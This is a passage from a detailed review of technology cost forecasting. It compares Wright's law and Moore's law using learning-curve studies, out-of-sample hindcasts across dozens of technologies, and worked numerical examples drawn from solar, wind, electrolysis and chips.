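Including research lowered the estimated rate of learning by doing in every case. Jamasb concluded that simple learning curves overstate the benefit of building more capacity, especially for newer technologies. The learning rate for research was usually higher than the rate for learning by doing, except for nuclear power, lignite and conventional coal.

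The individual figures deserve little confidence. Some of the records are very short, with only eight years for offshore wind. For solar thermal power, the second equation implies that doubling both capacity and research would lower cost by only about 7%, compared with 22.5% in the one-factor curve, so it did more than reassign part of the effect to research. The estimates also look more orderly than the data because Jamasb dropped the time variable when its coefficient was insignificant or had the wrong sign, and used a simpler model when the preferred one gave unreasonable results.

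Adding another variable can also change the estimates a great deal. Odam and de Vries used 44 yearly observations of wind power costs in Denmark, Germany, Spain and the UK. They first estimated rates of 3.4% for learning by doing and 14.2% for learning by searching. When they added average turbine size, the searching rate fell to 3.4% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Turbines had grown as research accumulated, with the average in Germany rising from 164 kilowatts in 1990 to 1,114 in 2000, so the data could not separate the two effects. Research may also have made the larger turbines possible, in which case holding size constant leaves part of the benefit of research out of the estimate.

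Time trends cause similar problems. *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves* (Söderholm and Sundqvist, 2007) also used wind power data from four western European countries, and found that learning rates could differ significantly depending on the equation. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that adding a time trend to some versions greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. In versions that included research, the effect of experience stayed fairly stable and the trend took over the effect of research instead. Research may have contributed little beyond general background progress, but that progress might itself consist largely of unmeasured research.

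The data can't settle this. Suppose, for example, that cumulative production grows at 20% a year and the knowledge stock at 10%, while cost falls at 6%, all as continuous rates. An equation with w at 0.3 and v at 0 fits perfectly, because 0.3 × 20% is 6%, and so does one with w at 0 and v at 0.6, because 0.6 × 10% is also 6%. If factories then double cumulative production while the knowledge stock stays the same, the first equation forecasts a 19% fall in cost and the second forecasts no change.

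Odam and de Vries also warn that the relationship between cost and capacity may be spurious. Two series that each drift over time can appear closely related even when neither affects the other. They could not rule this out in most of their tests, though with so few observations the tests would easily miss a real relationship.

### Steady progress and growing effort

A technology can improve at a steady yearly rate while the effort needed to improve it grows, as has happened with computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A chart of density against the date would not show this increase. If growth in density is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the 1970s size would now take about 36 years to double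 density, instead of two.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in a wide range of industries, products and firms. Exponential growth continued because research effort rose enough to offset the decline. Falling productivity is another reason to doubt patents as a measure of effort.

Extrapolating by date is risky because the effort behind the trend may stop growing. Chip density could then start to improve more slowly, even if the trend had shown no earlier slowdown.

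This does not show that cumulative effort would have predicted chip density better. The research workforce grew 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, cumulative researcher-years would have doubled about every ten years, a period in which density doubled five times. A forecaster could say that density doubles every two years or that it rises 32-fold with each doubling of cumulative research, and both rules would fit the same history. Someone using the second rule in the early 1970s would also have had to predict the 18-fold growth in the workforce.

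Causation may also have run partly in the other direction, if chip companies expected density to double every two years and hired as many researchers as that required. Separating the two rules would require data from a period in which research grew much faster or slower than usual, which a comparison of the workforce at two dates cannot provide. Bloom and colleagues also relate growth to the number of researchers working at the time rather than to the total research done up to then.

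### Deciding what belongs in the count

To calculate a learning rate, researchers must decide which products, places and costs belong together. *Experience Curves for Wind Power* (Neij, Dannemand Andersen and Durstewitz, 2004) reports that the cost of wind power after a doubling was between 83% and 117% of its previous level, depending on the system boundaries, period, manufacturers, turbine sizes and other choices. The upper figure is a 17% increase, although the paper describes the range as a reduction of 0–17%.

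Atouife and Jenkins examined the same problem for water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The core of the equipment, called the stack, comes in two main types. Alkaline stacks use relatively cheap materials such as nickel, while proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks need platinum and iridium. The industry had installed roughly 24 gigawatts of stacks, of which only about 1 gigawatt was PEM. Atouife and Jenkins assumed a learning rate of 20% and asked what it would take to cut the price of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt.

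Halving the price of PEM stacks would take about $3 billion of spending on stacks if they benefit only from their own production, and about $60 billion if both types share one learning curve. Either case requires just over three doublings of cumulative production, but doubling 24 gigawatts takes far more new equipment than doubling one gigawatt. Reaching $100 per kilowatt would take $41 billion in the first case and more than $890 billion in the second.

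Atouife and Jenkins assumed the learning rate rather than estimating it, but the choice of which technologies to count would affect an estimate too. Suppose the price of PEM stacks halves as their installed capacity grows from 1 gigawatt to 8.6, while nobody installs any more alkaline stacks. If we count only PEM, the learning rate is 20%. If we count both types, total capacity grows from 24 to 31.6 gigawatts, less than one doubling, so the same fall in price implies a learning rate of about 83%. A forecaster who uses the second rate after alkaline production resumes will expect PEM prices to collapse.

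A forecast also depends on which components it covers. Stacks account for less than half the cost of an electrolysis plant. The rest goes on supporting equipment, engineering and construction, for which Atouife and Jenkins assumed a learning rate of only 10%. If stacks make up 30% of the cost, the first doubling lowers the cost of the whole plant by 13%. As the stacks' share shrinks, so does the reduction from each doubling. The eleventh lowers the total by only about 11%, so the cost of the whole plant doesn't follow Wright's law exactly even if the cost of each component does.

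The forecast also depends on which countries' projects count. To bring the non-stack costs of American plants down to $1,000 per kilowatt, the United States would need to install about 54 gigawatts if it learned only from its own projects. If it learned equally from projects everywhere, the world would need to install about 189 gigawatts, but other countries could build most of that capacity.

Irwin and Klenow (1994, cited by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer) examined seven memory chips. They found that experience spilled over strongly between firms in different countries, but carried over between generations for only two of the chips. A worldwide production count for each generation would fit these results better than a single running total for all memory chips.

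## What the out-of-sample tests found

Wright's law and Moore's law both have plausible mechanisms, and the records of individual industries usually fit more than one explanation of why costs fell. Out-of-sample tests compare how well each formula would have forecast costs, without establishing why they fell. In the largest of these comparisons, by Nagy and colleagues, Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law did almost as well.

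### Six formulas for 62 technologies

The researchers used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data on both production and unit cost, provided the unit stayed the same. That gave them 62 technologies in four groups (chemicals, hardware, energy and other products), with records of 10 to 39 years.

They tested six formulas on these records. In the table, y is unit cost, t is the date in years, q is the year's production and x is cumulative production through the end of that year, so x − q is the total at the end of the previous year. The constants a, b and c differ by formula and technology.

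| Formula | Equation | What cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | log y = at + b | Time |
| Wright | log y = a log x + b | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | log y = a log(x − q) + b | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | log y = a log q + b | The year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log y = a log q + c log(x − q) + b | The year's production and earlier cumulative production |
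| Nordhaus | log y = at + c log x + b | Time and cumulative production |

Goddard's 1982 formula attributes all progress to economies of scale. Suppose factories have made 1,000 units of a product, including 100 last year, and make 200 this year. If every exponent is 0.3, cost falls by 19% under Goddard's formula, 5% under Wright's law and 3% under the lagged version.

### Scoring the forecasts

The researchers ran hindcasts for each technology from successive starting years, and gave the formulas that depend on production the output that actually followed.

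The test produced 37,745 errors across five formulas, or 7,549 for each, after Nordhaus's formula was dropped. Long records supply most of them. If the first forecast requires five years of data, a 10-year record yields 15 errors and a 39-year record yields 595. Many of the errors are also related. A forecast of the 1990 cost made in 1980 uses nearly the same data as one made in 1981, and a shortage in 1990 would throw off both. The test therefore provides far less evidence than 37,745 independent errors would.

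Nagy and colleagues ignored the sign of each logarithmic error and took its square root, because this made the errors easier to model as a straight line:

expected root error = α + β × (years ahead)

Here α is the intercept, which reflects the error present even in short forecasts, and β is the amount added for each further year. The logarithms are to base 10, so a root error is converted into a plain factor by squaring it and raising 10 to the result. Squaring a root error of 0.41 gives 0.168, and 10 to the power of 0.168 is about 1.5, so the actual cost was either about 1.5 times the forecast or the forecast divided by about 1.5.

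Some products are much easier to forecast than others, which could distort a comparison. For example, errors at long horizons can only come from long records, and if the products with long records happened to be stable, errors would seem to grow more slowly than they do. Fitting a separate line for each combination of formula and technology would avoid this but require 620 constants, many of them estimated from very little data.

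The researchers instead used what statisticians call a mixed-effects model:

root error = (α + a) + (β + b) × (years ahead) + remainder

The model gives each formula its own α and β, which apply to all technologies, and each technology its own adjustments, a and b, which apply to all formulas. It treats these adjustments as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so the researchers had to estimate only their spread and how they vary together. This reduced the number of constants to 16.

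The model accounts for overlapping forecasts by allowing residuals from nearby years to be correlated. However, it treats the residuals of different technologies as independent, which is doubtful for a sample with so many chemicals. A jump in the price of oil, for instance, could affect dozens of them at once. The significance tests may therefore overstate how firm the results are.

### Small differences between the formulas

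The intercepts of the five formulas ranged from 0.16 to 0.19, and their slopes from 0.024 to 0.028 a year. With an intercept of 0.16 and a slope of 0.025, a typical forecast is off by 8% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten and by a factor of 2.7 after twenty. The typical error after ten years would be a factor of 1.4 with the lowest intercept and slope in those ranges, and a factor of 1.7 with the highest.

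Goddard's formula did worst over short horizons, with a significantly higher intercept than the others. Nagy and colleagues concluded that cumulative production contains information that annual production doesn't, which suggests that learning plays some part alongside economies of scale. But Goddard's formula was not much worse, so scale may explain much of why costs are predictable. Output rarely dropped sharply in their data. Such drops would allow a better test, because Goddard's formula then forecasts rising costs while Wright's law forecasts falling ones.

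The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worst over long horizons. Its errors grew significantly faster than those of Goddard's formula or either version of Wright's law. The researchers blamed over-fitting, since the formula has an additional constant.

Nordhaus's formula, which they dropped for its large and inconsistent errors, has the same number of constants but a more serious problem. The logarithm of cumulative production tends to rise with time, so random variation in the data can push the two constants to absurd values whose effects largely offset each other. Suppose cumulative production has grown by 10% a year and cost has fallen by 5%. A fit might combine a time trend of +15% a year with a production exponent of −2, because 15% − 2 × 10% is −5%. If cumulative production then grows by only 5% a year, the same equation forecasts that cost will rise by 5% a year.

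Moore's law also did somewhat worse than Wright's law over long horizons. The difference in slope was borderline significant at the 5% level, and the Wright's law forecasts used actual future production. The test is therefore weak evidence for using Wright's law to forecast cost at a given date.

Nagy and colleagues suspected that the gap would widen over longer periods, because their earlier study had found that information technology improved at an increasing rate over a century. But Wright's law would forecast such an acceleration better only if production had sped up correspondingly, and the 2013 tests could not establish that because their records covered at most 39 years.

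Forecast errors varied far more between technologies than between formulas. The adjustments for individual technologies ranged from about −0.10 to 0.17 for the intercept and from −0.018 to 0.015 for the slope, roughly ten times the differences between the formulas. Raising only the slope adjustment from its lowest value to its highest increases the typical ten-year error from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of 2.1. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest products to forecast. A product's own history is therefore a better guide to how far to trust a forecast than the choice between Moore and Wright.

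The researchers used Moore's law and the error model to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. Using data from 1977 to 2009, they forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. These ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits, so costs outside them would not be surprising.

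Their forecast also dropped sharply in its first year, because it started from the fitted line and costs had recently risen above that line. Starting there amounted to assuming that the increase would disappear immediately.

### A test based on yearly changes

Lafond and colleagues avoided that assumption. They related the change in cost each year to the change in cumulative production, a method called first differencing:

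change in log y = −w × (change in log x) + shock

Shocks are permanent, as in the random-walk version of Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues preferred first differences partly because a line fitted to the levels of cost and production showed a standard warning sign of a spurious relationship in about half of their series. They acknowledge that differencing does not solve that problem well, because cumulative production grows so steadily.

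They estimated w by multiplying each year's fall in log cost by that year's rise in log cumulative production, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared rises. Years in which cumulative production grew more therefore get more weight. Suppose log cumulative production rises by 0.1 in one year while log cost falls by 0.05, and by 0.3 in the next while log cost falls by 0.09. The separate estimates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the combined estimate is 0.32.

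They tested 51 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had used to test Moore's law. They excluded DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it, and electric ranges because production had not grown. Each forecast used six years of data (five yearly changes) and extended up to 20 years ahead. As in the earlier test, they divided the errors by the usual size of the fluctuations in each technology's cost, then pooled them.

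Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. In the great majority of cases, forecasts from both laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Lafond and colleagues had expected Wright's law to do better because its forecasts used actual future production, while those from Moore's law used only past costs.

Its advantage appeared mainly at the longest horizons, where the researchers had few forecasts and placed little weight on the result. A 20-year forecast needs 26 years of data, and only seven of the 51 series are that long: milk, geothermal electricity, transistors, memory chips, solar modules, aluminium and magnesium. These allow 123 forecasts at that horizon, but 53 are for milk, whose production grew so steadily that the two laws are hard to distinguish.

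Which law fit better depended on the technology. Fit is measured here by the standard deviation of the part of the yearly change in log cost that a law leaves unexplained, so lower is better. Over the full records, Wright's law fit better for titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal (0.075 against 0.099 for Moore's law), and for solar modules (0.145 against 0.153). Moore's law fit better for hard disk drives (0.314 against 0.364 for Wright's law) and laser diodes (0.202 against 0.227). These figures are in-sample, so they show how closely each law fits the history rather than how well it would have forecast it.

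The method also gives the expected size of the error in advance. If σ is the standard deviation of the shocks, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is:

σ² × (τ + S²/P)

S is the total rise in log cumulative production over the forecast period, and P is the sum of the squared yearly rises in the past data. Suppose log production rose by 0.1 in each of the past five years, so that P is 0.05. For a ten-year forecast at the same growth rate, S is 1 and the bracket is 10 + 20, or 30. If log production rises twice as fast during the forecast period, S is 2 and the bracket is 10 + 80, or 90, which makes the typical error 1.7 times as large. Uncertainty about w therefore matters most when production speeds up, which is when a forecaster has the most reason to use Wright's law instead of Moore's.

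The observed errors were consistent with this model after Lafond and colleagues allowed 19% of each year's shock to carry over into the next. They got that figure by averaging their estimates for individual technologies, after removing nine extreme values. The carryover that best fit the forecast errors was around 40%, but it varied with the length of the data window and the forecast horizon, which they took as a sign that the model is not quite right. The error ranges are therefore useful, but less exact than the formula implies.

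### Why Alberth found a much larger gap

An earlier study, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), examined 12 technologies, including solar modules, memory chips, Brazilian ethanol and the Ford Model T. Lafond and colleagues report that the 2008 journal version found the experience curve "vastly superior" to a time trend.

Alberth measured forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production rather than in years. He fitted an experience curve to the first two data points of each series, forecast the price after one to six further doublings, then added another data point and repeated the process. One doubling typically took two to six years, and three took six to twelve.

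A likely reason for the large gap is that this design makes the errors of time trends larger when growth slows. Suppose a product's price falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which doubles every year at first but later only every three years. A time trend fitted to the early period forecasts a fall of 20% a year. Six more doublings take 18 years, by which time the price is at 26% of its starting level and the forecast is 1.8%, too low by a factor of about 15. Over six years, with only two doublings, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.4.

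The choice of technologies probably mattered too. Cumulative production of Sony's laser diodes doubled about 13 times between 1982 and 1994, and that of memory chips, measured in megabits, doubled about 21 times between 1974 and 1998. For isopropyl alcohol, one of the chemicals in Lafond and colleagues' sample, one doubling would take about 30 years at the recorded rate. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate changes, and fast growth leaves more room for it to change.

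Alberth's sample may therefore have been better suited to telling the laws apart, but it was small and selective. He chose technologies that were still growing and that, except for nuclear power, had enough data for forecasts at least three doublings ahead. He acknowledges that all had achieved some success. Only simple gas turbines, solar modules, memory chips and laser diodes had enough data for a forecast six doublings ahead, and a large advantage in so few technologies is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

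Experience curves did perform well in his sample in that their forecasts, on a logarithmic scale, were about as likely to be too high as too low. After six doublings of cumulative production, the average error was about 0.07 of a doubling in price, or 5%. A learning rate of 20% would have reduced the price by 74% over the same six doublings. But high and low errors cancel out in an average, so individual forecasts could still be far off.

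Forecasts whose logarithmic errors average zero can still be too low on average in dollars. If half of all prices are double the forecast and the other half are half of it, the logarithmic errors average zero, but the average price is 25% above the forecast. Alberth found this kind of bias, and it grew with the number of doublings. Anyone using an experience curve to budget for a technology should therefore expect to pay somewhat more than the central forecast.

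Small percentage errors can also make a forecast look better than it was if the cost barely changed. For electricity from combined-cycle gas plants, which use their exhaust heat to generate more power, Alberth made six forecasts two doublings ahead, a period of eight or nine years. The forecasts ranged from 18% below the actual cost to 10% above it. Over the full 16 years, the cost fell by only 22%, from 4.3 to 3.37 cents per kilowatt-hour. The largest error was nearly as big as this entire decline, and a forecast of no change might have done about as well.

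Some quantities that governments care about are much harder to forecast than the price. Alberth also estimated the total extra amount buyers would have to spend on ethanol before it became as cheap as petrol. Forecasts of this total were wrong by more than a factor of ten until buyers had spent about 70% of it. The total depends on where a gently sloping curve crosses a fixed price, and a small change in the slope can move that crossing point a long way.

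In Alberth's test, more data did not clearly improve forecasts. Forecasts made later in each series were less biased, but the spread of their errors was about 50% larger. Alberth considered this result inconclusive because it was sensitive to the choice of data. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that longer records made forecasts with Moore's law more accurate.

### Comparisons with experts and real forecasts

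Outside hindcasts, forecasters who use Wright's law also have to predict production. In a 2004 review of solar forecasts described by Alberth, Schaeffer found that engineering studies had always been far too optimistic about future costs. Some forecasts based on experience curves were just as bad, although he thought they could be fairly accurate with a longer record. The errors came partly from assuming that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue.

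In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared both laws with expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists how likely they think various future costs are. For six energy technologies, the laws' forecasts were more accurate overall than the experts', and the laws' ranges included the actual cost more often.

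However, the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) notes that all the methods tended to forecast slower cost reductions than occurred. If independent shocks had caused the errors, some costs should have turned out higher than forecast and others lower. Errors mostly in one direction suggest that something affected the whole energy sector, such as policies to support clean energy, so the technologies may not be separate tests. Neither law accounted for that influence, so the comparison is better evidence for using data than for choosing one law over the other.

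The same review describes a test of Moore's law in its original field. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the observations from those four years fell within the forecast ranges. But four years is a short test for a trend fitted to 44 years of data, and the result doesn't show whether a forecast based on production would have done better.

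Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) later used Wright's law in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers under different rates of deployment. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting the benefits to the climate. They justified the method by its record in hindcasts on more than 50 technologies.

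The hindcasts provide little support for the comparison between fast and slow deployment, because that comparison relies on Wright's law rather than Moore's and the two laws were almost equally accurate. They better support the general accuracy of the forecasts.

In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues called for stricter statistical testing of energy forecasts that rely on past data. One obvious improvement would be to test Wright's law using forecasts of future production, and then compare its cost errors with those of Moore's law at the same date. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for forecasting deployment with known accuracy, which could provide those production forecasts. Moore's law might well do better in such a test, since Wright's law had only a small advantage when tested with actual future production.

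### Limits of the data

Most of the evidence comes from overlapping datasets, so the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues and by Lafond and colleagues do not independently confirm each other. Both relied mainly on the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Lafond and colleagues say that the database was built from experience curves in the published literature rather than from a representative sample of products. Researchers are more likely to publish a curve when cost has fallen steadily, which probably makes both laws look more reliable than they are. Lafond and colleagues also kept only technologies that had improved significantly and whose production had grown, so their results are little help in predicting whether a new technology will improve at all.

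The sample is also less varied than you might expect from the number of technologies. Of Lafond and colleagues' 51 series, 40 are for chemicals, plastics, fibres or metals, and only a handful are for computing or electronics. Low-density polyethylene and aluminium each appear twice under different names, even though the researchers tried to remove series that were too similar.

Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of making plastics and many other chemicals. Both laws might have done much worse on those products a few years later.

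Half of the 51 series cover 15 years or less. With six years set aside for estimation, a 15-year series allows forecasts at most nine years ahead. Small differences in how fast errors grow have little time to add up, so a near tie was likely even if one law is considerably better in the long run.

Prices add another source of error. The Boston Consulting Group described a common pattern in which producers keep the price of a new product high while its cost falls, until competition forces a sudden drop. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, but the price stays the same for three doublings. Cost is then 51% of its original level, and a price war could cut the price in half within a year or two. Neither law would forecast this from past prices, even if cost had followed one of them exactly. Such errors affect both laws and make any real difference between them harder to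 detect.

The way Lafond and colleagues estimated early production may have made the forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law more alike. They assumed that production had grown steadily before the records began. Under that assumption, a product whose recorded output starts at 100 units and grows by 20% a year begins with 500 units of cumulative production, which also grows by 20% a year from the start. Under Wright's law with an exponent of 0.3, its cost would then fall by about 5% every year, as it could under Moore's law.

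If the record had instead begun with the first unit, cumulative production would rise from 100 to 220 in the second year, and cost would fall by 21%. The yearly fall would then shrink towards 5% as the total grew. Wright's law would differ sharply from Moore's in the early years, but adding an estimate of earlier production would hide the difference. This correction makes sense for an old product such as milk, but much less for one whose record starts near its invention. Lafond and colleagues applied it to every product, and describe this way of estimating early experience as largely untested.

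## Why the two laws give nearly the same forecasts

Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally well in the hindcasts because production of most of the products had grown at a steady percentage rate. With such growth, a constant percentage fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production is also a constant percentage fall each year.

### Sahal's identity

Sahal (1979), in *A Theory of Progress Functions*, was the first to point this out. Suppose cost falls exponentially at a rate m, as under Moore's law, and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g:

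y = B exp(−mt)

x = A exp(gt)

Here A is cumulative production at time zero. Rearranging the second equation gives the date at which cumulative production reaches any level x:

t = log(x/A) / g

Substituting that date into the first equation eliminates time:

y = B (x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent w of m/g. Conversely, if cost follows Wright's law and cumulative production grows at rate g, cost falls at a rate of wg a year, as under Moore's law. Both laws therefore fit equally well when cost has fallen exponentially and cumulative production has grown exponentially.

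Solar modules come close to this. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Multiplying that by the exponent of 0.380 gives 0.121, which matches the measured yearly fall in log cost. When the researchers extended both laws into the future, assuming that production would keep growing at its past rate, the central forecasts were almost identical.

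Nagy and colleagues estimated w, m and g separately for their 62 technologies and found that w was close to m/g throughout. If log production rises by exactly the same amount every year, a plot of log cost against log production is the plot against time with the horizontal axis rescaled. The fitted slopes must then satisfy w = m/g, even if costs fluctuate or rise. The match therefore confirms that production grew steadily, but not that either law describes costs well.

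The identity is less accurate for products whose growth was irregular. The table uses estimates from Lafond and colleagues. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly growth in log experience.

| Technology | Exponent w | Growth of log experience per year | Volatility of that growth | w × growth | Measured yearly fall in log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | 0.526 | 0.114 | 0.005 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
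| Solar modules | 0.380 | 0.318 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Transistors | 0.849 | 0.582 | 0.122 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Laser diodes | 0.270 | 0.824 | 0.633 | 0.222 | 0.293 |
| Polystyrene | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.149 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 0.357 | 0.337 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

The method used to estimate the exponent in Wright's law gives more weight to years in which experience grew quickly. If costs did not fall much faster in those years, the estimated exponent is low, and so is the yearly fall in costs it implies. For wind turbines, if experience grew at its average past rate, Wright's law would forecast a fall in costs of 2.5% a year, compared with 3.7% under Moore's law.

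### Why cumulative production is smooth

Annual production is often erratic, but the running total changes more smoothly. Suppose factories have made 1,000 units and normally make 100 a year, which raises the total by 10%. If output jumps to 150, the total rises by 15%, and if output drops to 50, it still rises by 5%. With an exponent of 0.3, cost falls by 4.1% at the higher output and 1.5% at the lower. Output differs by a factor of three, but the resulting costs differ by less than 3%, which ordinary price fluctuations could easily hide.

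*Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance*, a 2024 thesis, compares accumulation to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid fluctuations from a signal and keeps the slow ones. Lafond and colleagues worked out the size of the effect, assuming that log production follows a random walk with an average growth rate of g. Over the long run, cumulative production grows at about the same rate, and its volatility is approximately:

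σx² ≈ σq² tanh(g/2)

σq is the volatility of growth in annual production, and σx is the volatility of growth in cumulative production. The function tanh(g/2), the hyperbolic tangent, is close to g/2 when growth is slow and always stays below 1, so the total is always less volatile than annual output.

A rough argument shows where g/2 comes from. When growth is slow, a year's output is about a fraction g of the cumulative total, so a permanent 1% rise in output initially adds about g × 1% to the total's growth. This effect fades at a rate of about g a year as the total catches up. Summing the squares of these effects over all later years gives about g/2 times the variance of the original shock.

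If production grows at 0.10 a year, cumulative production is about 22% as volatile as annual production. At 0.60 a year, it is 54% as volatile, because recent output makes up more of the total. The two laws are therefore easier to tell apart for fast-growing technologies, if their growth is also uneven.

The approximation is rough for individual products. For solar modules, where g is 0.315 and σq is 0.202, the predicted volatility of experience is about 0.08, but the measured figure is 0.133. A likely reason is that the formula treats each year's growth as independent of the last. If fast years tend to follow fast years, their effects build up in the total instead of cancelling out. For primary aluminium the prediction is too high, at 0.054 compared with a measured 0.040. Experience was still much smoother than annual production for both products.

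The two laws' forecasts agree closely only if cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate. When output is constant, cumulative production still rises smoothly, but its percentage growth falls and the forecasts diverge.

### Why steady growth hides the exponent

Steady growth also gives the two laws the same expected forecast error. The variance for Wright's law was σ² × (τ + S²/P), where S is the rise in log experience over the forecast period and P is the sum of the squared past rises. Suppose log experience rises by r every year, and the forecaster has n past yearly changes. S is then rτ and P is nr², so r cancels out of S²/P and leaves τ²/n:

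σ² × (τ + τ²/n)

This is the formula for Moore's law, with σ in place of K. For solar modules, σ is slightly smaller than K, so Wright's law gives a slightly narrower error range.

When growth is uneven, Lafond and colleagues write the second term as:

S²/P = (τ²/n) × r_f² / (r_p² + σx²)

Here r_f is the average growth of log experience over the forecast period, r_p is its average in the past, and σx is its past volatility. A larger σx makes the term smaller, so if Wright's law is correct, irregular past production makes forecasts more accurate.

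In the earlier example, log experience rose by 0.1 in each of five years, and the bracket in the error formula was 30 for a ten-year forecast at the same growth rate. Suppose instead that the factories shut for three of the five years, and log experience rose by 0.25 in each of the other two. Average growth is the same, but P is 0.125 and the bracket falls to 18, which makes the typical error about 23% smaller. The effect of production can be estimated more accurately because, in the two busy years, it is larger relative to the yearly shocks.

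Irregular growth in experience matters even more for choosing between the laws. If a forecaster allows for both by adding a fixed yearly fall in cost to Wright's law, only years in which experience grew unusually fast or slowly help to estimate w, because the fixed yearly fall could explain the fall in cost in other years.

The published estimates allow a rough calculation of how well this would work. For solar modules, the standard error of w (the typical error in its estimate) rises from about 0.07 to 0.17 when the equation includes a time trend. An exponent of 0.38 would then be barely distinguishable from zero. For ethylene, the standard error rises from 0.14 to more than 3, so a forecaster using the 12 yearly changes on record could not distinguish an exponent of 0.5 from 0 or from 3.

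Neither law clearly fits better for products with more irregular growth. Titanium sponge fits Wright's law better, but polystyrene, wind turbines and laser diodes fit Moore's law better. These records cover only 12 to 25 years, and comparing yearly changes could miss learning that takes several years to affect costs.

Nagy and colleagues concluded that their database had too few cases of non-exponential production to tell the two laws apart. A better test needs large changes in the pace of production, such as those during wartime. Adding more products with steady growth would not help much.

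### When production changes pace

Suppose the growth rate of solar experience drops from 0.318 to 0.10 a year, while the exponent stays at 0.38 and the rate in Moore's law stays at 0.121. Moore's law forecasts that cost after ten years will be exp(−0.121 × 10), or 30% of its starting level. Wright's law forecasts exp(−0.38 × 0.10 × 10), or 68%. If experience instead grows at 0.50 a year, the Moore's law forecast is still 30%, but the Wright's law forecast falls to 15%.

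| Experience over the next ten years | Total after ten years, relative to today | Cost under Moore's law | Cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 0.318 a year | 24 times | 30% | 30% |
| Grows at 0.50 a year | 148 times | 30% | 15% |
| Grows with constant annual output | 3.7 times | 30% | 61% |
| Grows at 0.10 a year | 2.7 times | 30% | 68% |

For growth in cumulative solar production to drop suddenly from 0.318 to 0.10, annual output would have to fall by about 61% in the first year. After a long period of growth at 0.318, a year's output makes up about 27% of the cumulative total, so even constant output would raise the total by about 27% the following year.

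The forecasts therefore diverge slowly when output stops growing. In the first year of constant output, the forecast fall in cost is 8.7% under Wright's law and 11.4% under Moore's law. By the tenth year, the yearly fall under Wright's law has shrunk to 2.8%.

Random shocks could hide the difference for longer. After ten years of constant output, the cost under Wright's law would be about twice the cost under Moore's law. But by then, yearly shocks of 0.15 in log cost, typical for solar modules, would have built up to a typical error of a factor of 1.6. The gap would take about 15 years to exceed twice the typical error, even if the forecaster had known both rates exactly at the start. A slowdown in one industry is therefore unlikely to show quickly which law is more accurate.

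Such slowdowns are common, but they often come late. Way and colleagues note that the deployment of successful technologies tends to follow an S-curve, growing exponentially for a long time and then slowing as the market fills up. The exponential phase can last for decades. Energy from solar panels, for example, grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years. Data from those decades contain little evidence about what happens to costs once growth slows.

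In their fastest scenario for replacing fossil fuels, the growth of solar energy eventually slows to 2% a year. If cumulative production also settled at that rate, Wright's law with an exponent of 0.38 would forecast that costs fall by less than 1% a year, while Moore's law would still forecast a fall of about 11% a year.

### Two solar forecasts for 2050

Forecasts for 2050 have to allow for such a slowdown. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, assembled about 20,000 data points, with solar costs from 65 countries and onshore wind costs from 68. They divided the cost of electricity into parts so that they could forecast each one separately:

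cost per unit of electricity = (I × C + O) / Y

I is the investment needed per kilowatt of capacity, and C is the share of it that investors must recover each year. O is the yearly cost of operation and maintenance, and Y is the electricity produced per kilowatt each year. The researchers held C and Y constant on average and set O at a fixed share of I, so the forecast fall in the global cost comes from a fall in I.

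The investment in a solar plant consists of the modules and everything else, including other equipment, installation and permits. Both parts have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. These other costs set a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour for wind, which a single trend fitted to the total cost would miss.

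Extending the trends gives a median solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, compared with $43 for wind. Baumgärtner and Farmer describe these as Moore's law forecasts and note that Wright's law would give the same results if deployment kept growing at its current, roughly exponential rate. They don't expect it to, because at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then.

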